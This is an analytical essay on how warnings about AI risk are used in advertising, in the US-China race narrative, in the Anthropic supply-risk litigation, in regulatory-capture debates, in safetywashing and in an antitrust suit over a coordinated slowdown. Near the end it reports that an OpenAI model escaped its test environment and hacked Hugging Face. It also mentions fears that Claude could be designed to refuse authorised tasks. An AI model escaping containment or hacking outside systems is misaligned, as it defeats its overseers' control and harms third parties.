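The companies do not use danger to sell AI in their own advertisements. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. Some showed AI organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. If advertising executives thought fear of extinction sold subscriptions, some of these commercials would presumably have hinted at it. OpenAI's founders did not use fear in their launch announcement either. Musk told Altman in December 2015 that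 the whole point of the announcement was to attract talented people, and in the opening paragraphs they drafted, the two men promised to benefit humanity and did not mention catastrophe.

Customers' preferences also count against the argument. If Nielsen is right about Tay and ChatGPT, AI became popular after researchers made it behave better. A business that wants help with its accounts does not want a system that might escape human control, though it may like the idea that the system is clever enough to escape.

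Investors may be different, because they are buying a share of future profits and care more about how powerful the technology will become. A warning at Musk's lunch with Hassabis did lead Musk to invest, but he wanted to monitor the technology, which is an unusual reason to buy shares.

In October 2026, the month after Coxon's resignation, OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering trillion-dollar share offerings, according to Serazio. The result of such an offering would not show whether warnings attract investors. A warning from a company's own researcher might increase demand for its shares by making the technology sound powerful, or it might reduce demand by less than the company's growth increases it, and the share price could rise in either case.

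The risk warnings in a prospectus, the document a company gives investors before it sells shares, are also weak evidence about whether warnings attract investment. American law requires companies to disclose serious risks, and doing so protects them if investors later sue. A company that believed its technology could cause a catastrophe would have to say so even if this put investors off. A better test would be to show investors two versions of the same pitch, one with a warning about extinction and one without, and compare how much they offered.

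## When a warning becomes an argument for beating a rival country

OpenAI's founders, who were afraid of Google, reacted to warnings by deciding that someone would build the technology anyway and that it had better be the right people. A government can react in much the same way, though in Washington the fear is usually of China.

### From "the fate of humanity" to "we must have it first"

A superintelligence that could outperform every human expert could also outperform them at designing weapons, breaking into computers and planning a war. A country that had one a year before its rivals might be able to disarm them or dictate terms. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called this a "decisive strategic advantage" and presented it as a danger, but an official can also see it as a reason to build one first.

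The risk of losing control of superintelligence ought to be a reason not to hurry, but an official can believe in that risk and hurry anyway. Suppose, with invented figures, that superintelligence has a 10% chance of destroying humanity whoever builds it. If the United States stops and China carries on, the risk is still 10% and the United States has also lost the race. The risk is therefore a reason to slow down or stop only if slower work would make the technology safer or if China would stop too. This means the official's opinion of China can matter more than his or her opinion of AI. Neither the pause letter of March 2023 nor the one-sentence statement that followed it mentioned China, so others supplied that part of the argument.

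*Nature*'s 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to compete for it, and that this attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry.

In *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, Werner (2024) describes how leading AI labs also changed their language within about two years, from promising benefits for all humanity to describing a contest between nations. Werner calls this "securitisation", which means presenting something as a threat to survival so that extraordinary measures seem legitimate. This works only if the audience accepts that the threat is real. Werner thinks some companies wanted government money or lighter regulation, but the early writings of Altman and Amodei also show a sincere belief that the winner would take everything. Altman's 2015 emails to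 Musk fit this reading, though the rival at the time was Google.

### The American case, from 2017 to 2025

Much of this history comes from an article in Transformer, which discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving also funded some of the research centres involved. The article is unflattering about the centres, so it doesn't seem to have protected the funder, but its author isn't neutral, having also co-written a paper criticising the race narrative.

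In 2017 China's State Council announced that it wanted China to become a world leader in AI by 2030. American defence companies and technology firms soon cited the plan to support their own requests. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that year that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Facial recognition has little to do with superintelligence, so this version of the race argument did not come from warnings about extinction.

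In 2021, a national security commission set up by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter controls on exports of chip-making equipment. The AI Now Institute points out that when the commission closed that October, Schmidt and its executive director continued the work in a privately funded group, the Special Competitive Studies Project. The institute also describes how industry cited the race to oppose competition law. After a lobby group for large technology companies argued that new antitrust bills would endanger national security, 12 former security officials made a similar case in a letter. A *Politico* investigation found that all 12 had ties to organisations that large technology companies funded or were linked to.

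Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. In October 2022, the Biden administration restricted sales to China of these chips and of the equipment for producing them. According to a *WIRED* report cited by Transformer, several people who did key work on the policy had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre with Open Philanthropy funding, and at the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and had served with Schmidt's commission.

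The administration justified the controls mainly by China's military use of AI, and Matheny's career is not evidence that fear of extinction caused them. The controls could still appeal to someone who feared extinction, because they slowed one group of developers and showed that governments could limit access to computing power. But they restrained only China, and American companies could still train models as large as they liked.

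After ChatGPT's release, some members of the administration came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case at length in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He warned that "the free world's very survival is at stake" and called for a trillion-dollar programme to build power plants and computing capacity to beat China. Aschenbrenner had worked on controlling superintelligence and took the danger seriously. He thought a comfortable lead would give the United States time to make the technology safe. He soon started a hedge fund that invested in energy, chips and data centres, and it grew to more than $1.5 billion.

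In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies that would develop AI quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. Authoritarian countries could then become more democratic and share the economic benefits, or face an alliance with a superior, AI-equipped military. Amodei credited the idea to a draft from RAND, a research institute that also received money from Open Philanthropy.

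**The AI Action Plan, July 2025.** President Trump's advisers still saw AI as a race but disagreed about what winning meant. According to Transformer, Sriram Krishnan dismissed talk of imminent AGI as a harmful distraction that events had more or less disproved. For David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, winning meant that the world would run on American technology. The plan begins by announcing a race for "global dominance". It calls for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and more military use of AI, and it discourages states from making their own rules. It keeps some caution, asking for research on understanding and controlling AI systems and for tests of their risks to national security, but nothing in it would slow development.

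| Stage | Power and timing of AI | Main danger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| American reaction to China's plan, 2017–18 | A major industry by 2030 | Falling behind | More public money, fewer rules |
| Commission, 2021 | Vital to the economy and defence | China's progress | More spending, controls on chip-making equipment |
| Chip controls, 2022 | Vital to military power | China's military use of AI | Restrain China |
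| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Superintelligence by about 2030 | China winning, and loss of control | Build faster, then use the lead for safety |
| Amodei, 2024 | "Powerful AI", perhaps by 2026 | Authoritarian countries winning | Allies build quickly and restrict chips |
| Action Plan, 2025 | Global dominance, with no date for AGI | Losing the race | Fewer rules, more building and exports |

Of the four premises, only the belief that AI will be powerful survived every stage. The fear of losing control was prominent in Aschenbrenner's essay, but the plan a year later reduced it to a research topic. Aschenbrenner and Amodei understood the warnings and disagreed about the remedy, while Krishnan rejected the premise that AGI was near, so this was not a single message losing its meaning as people passed it on. The warnings probably had most influence between 2022 and 2024, when they helped to turn an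 ordinary contest over technology into a race that one country could win.

Companies can also use the race to argue for opposite policies, as Anthropic and Nvidia did when each took the position that suited it. Anthropic wanted tighter chip controls so that China would fall behind, whereas Nvidia, which sells the chips, called the controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

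### Is the rivalry real?

Lobbyists exploited the rivalry but did not invent it. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, warned that talk of a race could encourage developers to neglect safety and could make conflict more likely. But they also thought this talk reflected real changes in strategy, including China's announcement of its ambitions. China has since acted on some of those ambitions. Werner notes that it limited exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and announced a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund in May 2024.

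There is less evidence that China's government is racing towards AGI. Its main AI strategy, AI+, aims to spread AI through existing industries and does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The state planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a national AGI programme would need to do. The Chinese developer Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. However, the government could change its mind or keep a programme secret, and several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI.

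Even if both countries are racing, it doesn't follow that either should give up safety rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) says the case for giving them up assumes that the lead will last, that rules slow companies down considerably, and that the extra speed improves national security more than the missing safeguards harm it. Abiri disputes all three assumptions. On the first, the measured performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and such a short lead isn't worth giving up safeguards for.

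Someone who expects AI to improve very suddenly would reply that a lead of a few months might be enough. So the disagreement is partly about timing, and figures on how quickly rivals have caught up so far cannot settle it. The figures count more against officials who want fewer rules but do not expect AGI soon, because those officials cannot argue that a brief lead would decide everything.

The race argument doesn't always succeed. As Abiri notes, supporters of the ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that America would lose to China without it. The Senate rejected the ban anyway. In California, opponents used the same argument against the bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

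### Do people think they have to choose?

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, tested several messages about the race on 2,000 Americans in June 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT. Everyone first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group of about a quarter of the participants read nothing more. The others read one of three texts:

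- **Nationalism:** the United States should invest much more to stay ahead, with a quotation from a leaked government memo about China's "21st Century Manhattan Project".
- **Risk of war:** the two countries might rush to deploy military AI that they could not control, with a quotation from Musk naming competition over AI as the most likely cause of a third world war.
- **Common humanity:** the same passage about military AI, but with a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking, who warned of the dangers and said that AI could also be created for the good of the world.

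Participants then rated two statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). One was that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that the United States should work hard to cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages.

People's views on military investment were almost unrelated to their views on cooperation, with a correlation of −0.05. Many people did not treat the two policies as alternatives.

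Only the text on the risk of war clearly changed opinion, and Zhang and Dafoe write in their summary that it decreased support for military investment "slightly". In their appendix, 46% of those who read the text agreed with more investment, compared with 49% of the control group, while 20% disagreed, compared with 14%. Zhang and Dafoe also write that the text reduced agreement by 27%, which is probably the relative fall in the average score, not the share of participants who changed sides. Without the people who answered "I don't know", the average score among those who read the text was about 0.43, roughly 31% below the control group's 0.62, so Zhang and Dafoe may have used a slightly different calculation.

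Even this effect is uncertain. The text with Hawking's quotation contained the same passage about uncontrollable military AI, yet that group's average score was 0.61, almost the same as the control group's. Musk's mention of a world war may have made the difference, but it could also have been luck, because three texts and two statements gave the researchers six chances to find an effect. Since the control group also read about an arms race, the experiment cannot show how the race narrative itself affects people.

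More recent polls suggest that people still want both safety and the lead. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports on a survey of 2,000 Americans that spring. Asked how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI, 37% gave the top score of 10, and 72% gave at least 6. The figures for concern about Chinese leadership were almost identical. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China. RAND takes this as a sign that the worry comes from wider views of China. This is some evidence against the idea that the AI industry created the fear, though lobbyists mostly try to persuade officials, whom the survey did not cover.

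Unlike RAND, the polling firm Change Research asked people what they would give up for the lead, in a survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Republicans were less keen than Democrats, but more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. In a March 2025 survey, a majority also wanted stricter rules at the expense of competitiveness, and a majority wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress.

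A politician can therefore quote a poll in support of either policy. Change Research also offered voters a fairly mild choice, telling them only that the country might lose its lead. If it had told them that China would certainly build superintelligence first, more of them might have chosen to race.

### How American warnings look from China

Chinese officials have treated AI safety both as a shared problem and as a possible excuse for other countries to hold China back. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, published in October 2023, called for AI to remain under human control. It also opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI, an apparent reference to American policy. Two weeks later, China signed the Bletchley declaration on the dangers of advanced AI.

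Some of the Americans who warned that AI could be catastrophic also wanted to deny China the chips to build it. Under Amodei's proposal, democracies would develop the technology first and then offer to share its benefits on their own terms. A Chinese reader could reasonably conclude that caution was meant mainly for China. Werner warns that if Chinese leaders believed that falling behind would mean permanent subjection, they would have good reason to spend heavily on catching up, steal American models or disrupt the production of advanced chips, even by attacking Taiwan. As of 2026, their strategy suggested that they did not believe this.

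Other Chinese experts share the concern behind the warnings. Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, joined Bengio and other researchers in writing a 2023 paper that warned of losing control of advanced AI. In 2026 two Chinese scientists joined Senator Bernie Sanders at the US Capitol to discuss cooperation on regulation. American conservatives accused Sanders of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. The head of the American Edge Project, a Meta-funded advocacy group, said that lawmakers who called for more regulation were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

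The race narrative may have weakened advocates of caution in China too. Samm Sacks, an American researcher on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released the AI Action Plan in July 2025. She told Transformer that one Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made it very hard for people in China who were arguing for guardrails. The claim makes sense, because Chinese officials who want fewer rules can cite competition with the United States, just as American officials can cite competition with China. But it rests on one anonymous, secondhand remark, and the speaker may have found it convenient to blame the United States. To test it, researchers would need to compare Chinese proposals on AI safety from before and after the plan's release, or interview the officials who turned them down.

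### How limits on use became a security risk

Anthropic supported the race with China, but in 2026 the American government declared the company a risk to national security. The dispute concerned two limits on how the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, could use Anthropic's AI model, Claude. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The department did not treat these limits as a security problem at the time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and later an agreement worth up to $200 million.

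In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen. On 24 February 2026 the secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Anthropic's representatives that their concerns were "understandable" but that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave them three days to agree. If they refused, he would either label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits, on the ground that Claude was essential to national security.

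Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and accused the company of putting American lives at risk, and Hegseth announced the supply-risk label. Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued that the government typically reserves the label for companies from adversary countries, and that the department could simply have stopped buying Claude.

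Two courts, ruling under different laws, reached opposite conclusions. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. It said instead that it did not trust Anthropic, and cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin thought the government would not have kept negotiating with Anthropic if it had really feared sabotage.

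On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the government's other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorised tasks (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin had found that Anthropic could not access Claude once the department had installed it, but the company could still build its objections into a later version. When the appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation, it gave weight to the country's active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

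Thayer (2026) makes a serious argument for the department's position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the armed forces face uncertainty when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. Commanders cannot easily plan around a system whose maker may object. This is a good reason to choose another supplier, which Lin agreed the department was free to do, but a weaker reason to bar defence contractors from any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military, as Hegseth's first order had done.

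Amodei had argued that AI could determine which countries dominate the world. A government that believes this can easily conclude that no private company should decide how its armed forces use the technology. The two limits had little to do with superintelligence, but the case matters to anyone in the industry who issues a warning. The documents the government submitted to justify its actions included Amodei's January 2026 essay, which called for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies. Other companies that sell to the government now have a reason to keep similar concerns to themselves.

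## When a warning is read as a bid for commercial advantage, or used as one

The Trump administration suspected Anthropic of wanting power over the armed forces. A more common suspicion is that AI companies give warnings to make money, especially by getting rules that will keep out competitors. A company's lobbying can show what it wanted from the government, but an accusation that it uses safety arguments for gain only shows what the accuser thinks, and some accusers also sell AI products.

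### Bootleggers, Baptists and regulatory capture

In 1976 the American economist Bruce Yandle joined a government council that reviewed proposed regulations. He was surprised to find that people in the regulated industries did not always oppose costly rules, and sometimes feared he would get rid of the rules. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle explained that industries want protection from competition, new technology and losses, and that a carefully written rule can provide it while seeming only to serve the public.

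His example was the laws that closed American bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers supported them because their legal competitors had to shut for the day. Regulators were content because the laws were easy to administer.

The two groups don't have to meet or plan anything together, and the Baptists can be sincere. The bootleggers' profits also don't show that the law is bad, since closing the bars may still reduce drinking. Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), called his theory "perhaps novel but crude". The theory identifies who might gain from a rule, but someone still has to show that they helped bring it about.

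Critics fear regulatory capture. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues count a policy as capture only if it goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. Lobbying for a rule that serves the public interest is therefore not capture, and neither is failed lobbying for a rule that harms it.

In the classic version of regulatory capture, which the economist George Stigler described in 1971, established companies seek strict rules because newcomers will find them harder to meet. A hypothetical safety audit costing $5 million would hardly matter to a company with sales of $10 billion but would ruin one with sales of $6 million. If the rule applies only to the largest developers, however, the small company pays nothing and may even gain. Anyone who suspects capture should therefore check a proposal's size threshold.

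Later researchers broadened the idea to include companies that weaken or prevent rules. The difference matters for AI because the two versions predict opposite behaviour.

### The accusation of 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should create an agency to license the development of AI above a certain level of capability, with the power to withdraw the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. He also proposed outside audits and tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself. Two weeks later he signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, as did Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis. A suspicious reader could think Altman was using the danger of extinction as an excuse for a licensing scheme that would benefit his company.

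In June the investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's theory to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His bootleggers were chief executives who would make more money if regulation created a cartel of government-approved suppliers, protected from start-ups and open-source software. In October Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were creating fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting regulatory capture.

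All three accusers had a stake in the outcome. Andreessen's firm and Ng's fund invested in AI start-ups, and Meta was giving away its Llama models for others to build on. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of companies whose accusations of capture seem to serve their own interests, citing Andreessen and LeCun among their examples. The accusation could still be right. If the agency had set a low threshold, a university or a volunteer group might have struggled to get a licence that OpenAI could easily obtain.

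Altman tried to answer the charge before most of his accusers made it. Two days after the hearing, he wrote on Twitter that regulatory capture was bad and that the rules should exempt small start-ups and open-source models below the threshold. Congress never created the proposed agency, so the threshold was never set.

OpenAI's lobbying in Europe is better evidence of what it wanted. In June 2023 TIME published documents showing that the company had urged European officials not to treat its general-purpose systems as "high risk" under the AI Act, a category with strict obligations. A company that wanted regulation to burden its competitors would have had less reason to object. OpenAI may have wanted rules for future systems but few for the products it was already selling.

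### Who lobbied for what in California

A clearer test came in 2024, when California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors and protect whistleblowers. The state could have sued a company whose failure to take care led to a catastrophe, such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage.

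OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. If large developers had wanted strict rules to keep out small competitors, they would probably have supported it, or at least asked for a lower threshold. OpenAI wrote in August that the bill could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should set such rules. Andreessen's firm, Ng and LeCun also opposed it, which put the accusers of 2023 on the same side as some of the companies they had accused.

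By contrast, Anthropic asked legislators in July to drop a planned state agency and rely more on penalties after a disaster than on enforcement beforehand. After legislators accepted some of its requests, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk, who owned xAI, also said California should probably pass it. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter of support, some openly disagreeing with their employers.

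Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Andreessen had warned of rules that would crush small developers, but Newsom rejected this bill partly because it did not cover them.

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill from the same senator. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train the most advanced models must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report serious incidents to the state and may not punish employees who warn of dangers. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million, but the law requires no outside audit. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had already signed up to similar federal or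 European ones.

| Proposal | Who would have to comply | What large developers did |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing, 2023 | Developers above an undefined level of capability | Altman proposed it |
| EU AI Act, 2022–23 | Makers of "high-risk" systems | OpenAI asked for its general-purpose systems not to count |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Developers of models costing over $100 million | OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it; Anthropic gave qualified support after changes |
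| SB 53, 2025 | Mainly companies with revenue over $500 million | Anthropic endorsed it; OpenAI asked for other regimes to count |

Altman's proposal had no details, and otherwise most large developers tried to prevent or soften rules. Stigler's version of capture predicts the opposite, though the broader version fits. Whether their efforts amounted to capture depends on whether the veto was against the public interest, which the bill's supporters and opponents disagree about.

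Anthropic comes closest to Yandle's bootlegger. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that a large company may want its existing practices written into law, because it would have to spend little more to comply while its competitors caught up. Anthropic had been publishing a policy on catastrophic risks since 2023, and SB 53 required other developers to do something similar. But Anthropic's advantage was probably small, because most start-ups are exempt from the law's main duties, which apply to companies with more than half a billion dollars in revenue, and OpenAI and Google had already published plans of their own.

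### What interviews and news reports show

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with experts on AI policy in January and February 2024, before the fight over SB 1047. The experts included a congressional staffer, academics and people at think tanks in the United States and Europe. Most worried that industry would get weak regulation or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation to limit competition, and two of those experts doubted it. One said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when the billion-dollar cost of training a model already keeps newcomers out.

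Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think American AI policy had been captured, though many disliked how much influence companies had. In 15 interviews, experts described agenda-setting, where companies influence which problems and solutions officials discuss. Some companies told officials that regulation would make the US lose the race with China. Others published voluntary safety policies, which one expert thought essentially set the agenda for regulation. Companies that supported regulation in public were often much less supportive in private, according to reports that Wei and colleagues cite.

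Some experts also pointed to personal connections between government and AI companies. One recalled that a senior aide to Chuck Schumer had left to become an executive at Microsoft, the only company with two representatives at Schumer's first AI Insight Forum. Two others mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister who joined the start-up Mistral and lobbied for an exemption from parts of the EU's AI Act. Mistral's example shows that small newcomers can seek special treatment too.

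These are the impressions of a small group, many of whom the researchers could easily reach. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models, which made it easier to speak freely but left out people who knew the companies' plans. The researchers also showed each expert a table of ways industry might exert influence, which could have prompted some answers. The interviews are better evidence of how influence might work than of how common it is.

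In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 "mechanisms" of capture, from lobbying and bribery to exaggerating what a technology can do, and looked for them in 100 news articles. They found 249 instances, and only 11 articles contained none.

Forty-nine of the articles also included an argument that the researchers thought served to justify capture. These arguments fell into 11 groups. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 articles, followed by complaints about red tape in 15. Other groups included the national interest and competitiveness. None of the 11 was the argument that AI is so dangerous that only a few large companies should build it. If companies often used warnings of extinction to win favourable rules, that argument should have appeared on the list.

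The total of 249 is weaker evidence than it seems, because it depends heavily on which articles were chosen. Researchers had shared 25 of them in a private forum where they were collecting stories about this subject. The other 75 were Reuters articles from around the time of three AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first group but only 3% of the second.

Two people read each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same mechanisms for 44, and none of the same for 35. They then discussed their differences and settled on a final list. The categories were also very broad, and included breaking copyright or privacy law, which may be wrong without affecting regulation. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how much capture had occurred.

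### Safetywashing

A company can benefit from talk of safety even if no government passes a rule. It can present an ordinary improvement in its product as progress on safety, a practice Richard Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing" in a 2024 paper.

They wanted to know how easily safety benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, would allow this. They collected the results of dozens of language models on tests of general ability, such as knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. They combined these into a single capability score for each model using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average that best captures the differences between the models. Then they ranked the models by capability and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation close to 1 means that the safety benchmark mostly shows which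 models are more capable.

Many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. For TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, the correlation was about 0.8. A company that did no safety work could therefore expect its next model to score better. Other benchmarks correlated little with capability. On tests of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models were generally more dangerous.

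OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4 in March 2023 shows how gains from safety work and gains from general capability can appear side by side. The company said it had spent six months making the model safer and more aligned. As evidence, it reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to respond to requests for forbidden content and 40% more likely to give factual answers. The first figure probably reflects deliberate safety training, since a more capable model does not automatically refuse more requests. Some of the second could have come simply from the model knowing more.

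More accurate answers are still good for users, and a company that reports them as safety results isn't necessarily trying to mislead anyone. But it is a problem when officials take accuracy figures as evidence that our ability to control AI is keeping up with its capabilities.

Ren and colleagues measured the opportunity for safetywashing, not how often companies do it, and their correlations come from models that are now old. Birhane and colleagues later included a related practice, "ethics washing", among their 27 mechanisms, defining it as posing as a guardian of ethics or safety without meaningful action. But they coded news reports and did not check companies' claims against test results. Researchers could measure safetywashing directly by collecting the safety claims in companies' announcements and counting how many rest on benchmarks that mainly track capability.

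### Is AI safety a corporate plot?

The accusation returned in 2026 from across the political spectrum. An article from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, compares AI safety campaigners to the Baptists who sincerely supported bans on alcohol sales, and large AI companies to the bootleggers who profited from those bans. It argues that their combined pressure could produce the same result as direct lobbying by industry, and it favors private arrangements such as insurance and voluntary standards.

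The institute's evidence mostly concerns motive. The institute points out that leadership in AI has passed between five or six companies, with ten more close behind, and that prices adjusted for quality have fallen by about 80% since 2023. These conditions could well make established companies want protection from competition, but they also suggest that the companies had not obtained any.

Writing from the left, Ahmadzai argues in *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* (2026) that companies are staging a panic to escape responsibility and to invite rules that suit them. His main example is the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment in July and hacked Hugging Face. He thinks calling the model a rogue agent distracts from human failings such as flawed procedures and reckless competition.

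That is a fair warning about language, but calling a model hard to control does not excuse the people who built it, just as the danger of tigers does not excuse someone who keeps one. The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable in cases like this.

In October Alexander replied to all such theories with three arguments. The first is that experts without ties to big companies are as worried as experts with them. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun for their work on deep learning, have become prominent campaigners. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost him shares worth $2 million. LeCun, who says he isn't worried, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

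Some of this is overstated. Hinton worked at Google for a decade before resigning to speak freely. Alexander cites a survey showing widespread concern among AI researchers, but he gives no matching figure for company employees, so the survey can't establish that the two groups are equally worried. Still, the argument is strong enough to refute the claim that companies invented the danger. It does not refute Yandle's theory, which always includes sincere campaigners because a rule that only bootleggers wanted would be much harder to pass.

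Alexander's second argument is that the heads of AI companies were worried before they had companies. The best evidence is about Amodei. A 62-page record of a discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, dated October 2013, shows him debating the risk from superintelligence when he did not work in the technology industry. In a 2017 podcast he said he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could be persuaded to cooperate. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI might build a coalition of AI labs to eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. So when Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown in 2026, he had held the idea for at least nine years.

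These documents make it very unlikely that Amodei invented his fears to raise Anthropic's share price, but they show less about what companies do with such fears. People in the same company can want different things from the same warning. Hedley recalled that when he presented his plan, Greg Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win. An expert at a think tank similarly told Wei and colleagues that some people in industry support regulation sincerely, but that others with more selfish goals may co-opt their positions, even by accident.

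The third argument is that such plots would be "incredibly dumb". Telling customers, voters and regulators that a product might kill everyone is a risky way to seek a commercial advantage. In September 2026, calls for a slowdown led to a lawsuit against the companies and an accusation of conspiracy from the president. But companies sometimes adopt foolish plans, and a modest version of this one is sensible. A company that expects regulation anyway can use its reputation for caution to influence the details.

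Sincere belief and commercial benefit can therefore go together. The R Street Institute acknowledges that people in an industry may join such a coalition because they share the campaigners' concerns. Someone can be sure that AI needs regulation and still unknowingly prefer the version easiest for their own company. Old emails won't reveal this bias, so it is more useful to look at what a company does when a rule would cost it more than its competitors, and at whether its lobbyists ask for the same things in private as its chief executive does in public.

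### When agreeing to slow down looks like collusion

On 12 September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development so that safety could catch up. Altman, Musk and Hassabis responded favourably that day. Six days later, subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, in federal court in California, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

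The four named plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other subscribers across the country. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than competition would have forced them to, so customers get less for their money. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of making this agreement publicly. Cartels usually meet in secret, but announcing an agreement doesn't make it legal.

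The plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation or for an exemption from antitrust law, which forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict competition. Their lawyer, Nick Rowley, accepted the warning and used it to attack the companies' remedy. He said that AI "will quickly spin out of human control and could kill us all" if private agreements between powerful companies governed its safety.

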